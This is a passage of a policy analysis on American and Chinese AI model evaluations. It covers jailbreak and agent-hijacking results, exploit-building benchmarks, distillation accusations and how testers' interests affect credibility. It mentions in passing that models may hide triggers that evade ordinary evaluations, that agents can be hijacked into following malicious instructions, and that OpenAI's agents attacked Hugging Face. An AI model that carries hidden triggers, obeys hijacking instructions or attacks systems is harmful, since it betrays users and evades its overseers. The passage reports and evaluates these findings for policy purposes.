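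The 35% figure was probably right for those two models on those benchmarks, but it was a poor basis for a general statement. Seven months later, CAISI published a result in V4's favour, which is some evidence that the Commerce Department doesn't dictate CAISI's numbers.

### When a competitor runs the test

Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 supports restrictions on a competitor, and members of Congress soon used it to argue for them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen of two House committees wrote in the foreword to their November 2026 report that "an American frontier AI developer" had found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. They described Mythos Preview as "deemed too dangerous for general release".

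That sentence doesn't name Anthropic, which ran the test, built the model used for comparison and decided to restrict that model. A reader who knew this might want a second opinion. Other testers found that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's average score on ExploitBench but reached the highest stage less often, which supports part of the claim. Outsiders can repeat Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 much more easily than they can repeat Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude.

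### What lawmakers and agencies did with the findings

Some restrictions came before any systematic test. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that NASA and the US Navy had told staff not to use DeepSeek. This was months before the Action Plan. CAISI's report then gave supporters of a wider ban something to cite. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win votes from both parties for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act.

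A ban of this kind has a reasonable basis independent of CAISI's work, because DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to China. CAISI's jailbreak and hijacking results apply to the weights wherever they run, so they are a reason for caution about downloaded copies too.

The House investigation began on 29 April 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, and cited concern that Chinese companies were copying American models' abilities. Over seven months, the committees collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor) and received classified briefings.

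The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) page announces the report, which came out on 20 November, with the title "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". According to the findings, American companies choose these models for more ordinary reasons: they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. These findings are also hard to reconcile with the 2025 message that DeepSeek was the expensive option.

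The chairmen's recommendations have five aims: building American alternatives, finding out which models are in use, sharing threat information, punishing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

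The test results give more support to the recommendation to identify which models are in use than to a general ban. A company can't apply CAISI's warnings about a model it doesn't know it has. A ban based on country of origin would treat GLM-5.2 and R1-0528 alike, even though CAISI found large differences in how well they resist attack.

The chairmen write that Chinese models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible, and a hidden trigger would be hard to find. But a clean test result can't count against this claim, so it needs positive evidence, such as a trigger that others can reproduce.

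The foreword also cites breaches of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, reportedly carried out with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, the attack is more direct evidence of harm than any benchmark, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed or whether an American open-weight model would have done just as well.

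Congress has also considered a bill to promote American open models "while publicising the risks" of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such a law would determine, before any testing, which country's risks to publicise.

### Assessments within 72 hours

CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Remler complained in June 2026 that the department had published only three, each weeks or months after the model came out and after the technical work was finished. One later assessment was quicker, but none has met her deadline.

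| Model | Launched | CAISI's findings published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug 2026 | 17 Sept 2026 | 34 |

The case for publishing assessments quickly is strong for open-weight models. The K3 assessment was useful partly because it came out before the weights. The complaint about delays in publishing finished work also has some support, since the GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but appeared nine days later.

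But three days is too short to test a new model reliably. Under such a deadline, Japan's AI Safety Institute might have published its first result for GLM-5.3, which was faulty and falsely reassuring. A short preliminary notice followed by a full report would address most of Remler's concern with less risk. UK AISI and CAISI began roughly this way with K3.

Remler's report also shows how an old result can keep circulating. Her summary says in the present tense that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions. CAISI's figure was for R1-0528, a model from May 2025. By the time Remler published, DeepSeek had released V3.1 and V4, and CAISI hadn't published a hijacking result for V4.

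### The distillation accusations

American officials and companies have also accused Chinese developers of building their models by illicit distillation. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to copy leading American models. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, traces the accusation to reports that OpenAI had found evidence soon after R1's release.

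DeepSeek's reply covers only part of the charge. In material that Stanford CRFM quotes, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it didn't intentionally add such material in the last phase of that training. The presence of those answers could explain why a DeepSeek model might sometimes sound like ChatGPT, but the reply doesn't address the later training that turned the base model into R1.

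In April 2026 the White House accused China of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The House chairmen add that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs. This claim is specific enough to check, but mostly by the American companies, which hold the account records and also compete with the accused developers.

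The White House memorandum also claimed that models distilled this way only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tested that claim on ten hacking scenarios based on unpublished flaws, including one that allowed account takeovers at a large American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, which Z.ai had allegedly copied, but worse than the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ten scenarios are too few to rank the models precisely, but they are enough to cast doubt on the idea that distilled models are always weaker.

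People have used distillation to explain both the strengths and the weaknesses of Chinese models. The House chairmen say it lets Chinese developers close the gap, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it may explain why K3 fell short at building exploits. Both could be true of different skills. But since distillation could explain either a high or a low benchmark score, the score is weak evidence for it.

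The origin of a model's abilities hardly matters when judging its danger, because GLM-5.3 builds the same exploits whether or not Z.ai distilled it from another company's models. Distillation matters more for forecasts, because if Chinese developers depend on it heavily, blocking their access to American models should slow them down.

### Responses from China

Chinese leaders have mostly responded by describing the competition differently. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai on 17 July that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not one country's solo performance. Chatham House thought the argument over whose models to use distracted from the week's more important news, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

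China's security officials warn about American models in much the same terms that Washington uses about Chinese ones. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports on a September article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and said such abilities seriously threatened China's critical infrastructure. He didn't claim anyone had used either model against China.

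Chen's interests are easy to see. He listed a threat to "political security" ahead of hacking, criticised export controls and closed models, and did not mention China's own hacking operations. Even so, his warning is consistent with British and American test results, in which the closed American models are the most capable at hacking.

The Chinese journal 文化纵横 (Wenhua Zongheng) published a translation of Remler's report, with an introduction that calls it a product of "confrontational" thinking and says the security threats it describes ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. The introduction attacks the motives behind the report but doesn't dispute any particular test score. The headline presents the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing. An official at China's internet regulator went further and accused some countries of inventing test reports.

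### Which findings have support from both sides

Readers can't remove the testers' interests, but they can check whether someone with the opposite interest found the same thing. A report of a weakness is stronger evidence when it comes from a tester who would prefer good news. As an invented example, suppose that a tester who wants bad news about a model reports a weakness 95% of the time when it is real and 60% of the time when it isn't. A reader who started at even odds should be only 61% confident in the weakness after that report. If the developer's own tester, who would prefer good news, reports a weakness 60% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, that report alone should raise the reader's confidence from even odds to 92%.

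| Finding | Main source | Support from a party with other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks defeat DeepSeek's refusals | CAISI, Cisco, FAR.AI | DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, and Concordia's test paid for by DeepSeek |
| V4 can't reliably attack a whole network alone | Concordia | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 can build working exploits | Z.ai | CAISI, Anthropic, Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| Chinese models follow official positions | CAISI | A Chinese safety benchmark that rewards such answers |
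| DeepSeek agents are 12 times as easy to hijack | CAISI | None published |
| An American model cost 35% less than V3.1 | CAISI | None published |
| Claude withstands attacks that work on GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | None published |
| DeepSeek did worst on bioweapons information | Anthropic | None published, and no data |
| DeepSeek unlawfully distilled American models | House committee, OpenAI | Partial denial by DeepSeek |

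American and Chinese testers describe much the same behaviour on political content, but American testers score it as a fault and Chinese testers score it as safe.

A finding from a single source can also be credible if it goes against that source's interest. CAISI is part of a department that promotes American AI, so its reports that V4 was cheap to run and that GLM-5.2 resisted every published hijacking attack are more credible than its reports of weaknesses found on private tests.

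Agreement between scores is weaker evidence if one party has repeated the other's number. Shen reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4% on ExploitBench in the joint test. Z.ai published the same two figures three weeks later. It may have measured them itself, but a match to the decimal place on both models suggests that it took them from the official results. Japan's test is a better check because the Japanese institute ran the models itself and published a somewhat different score.

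The findings in the table that lack outside support may still be true. The hijacking claim would be among the easiest to check. CAISI could give its private test to Japan's institute, which could then run it on R1-0528, newer Chinese models and open-weight American ones.
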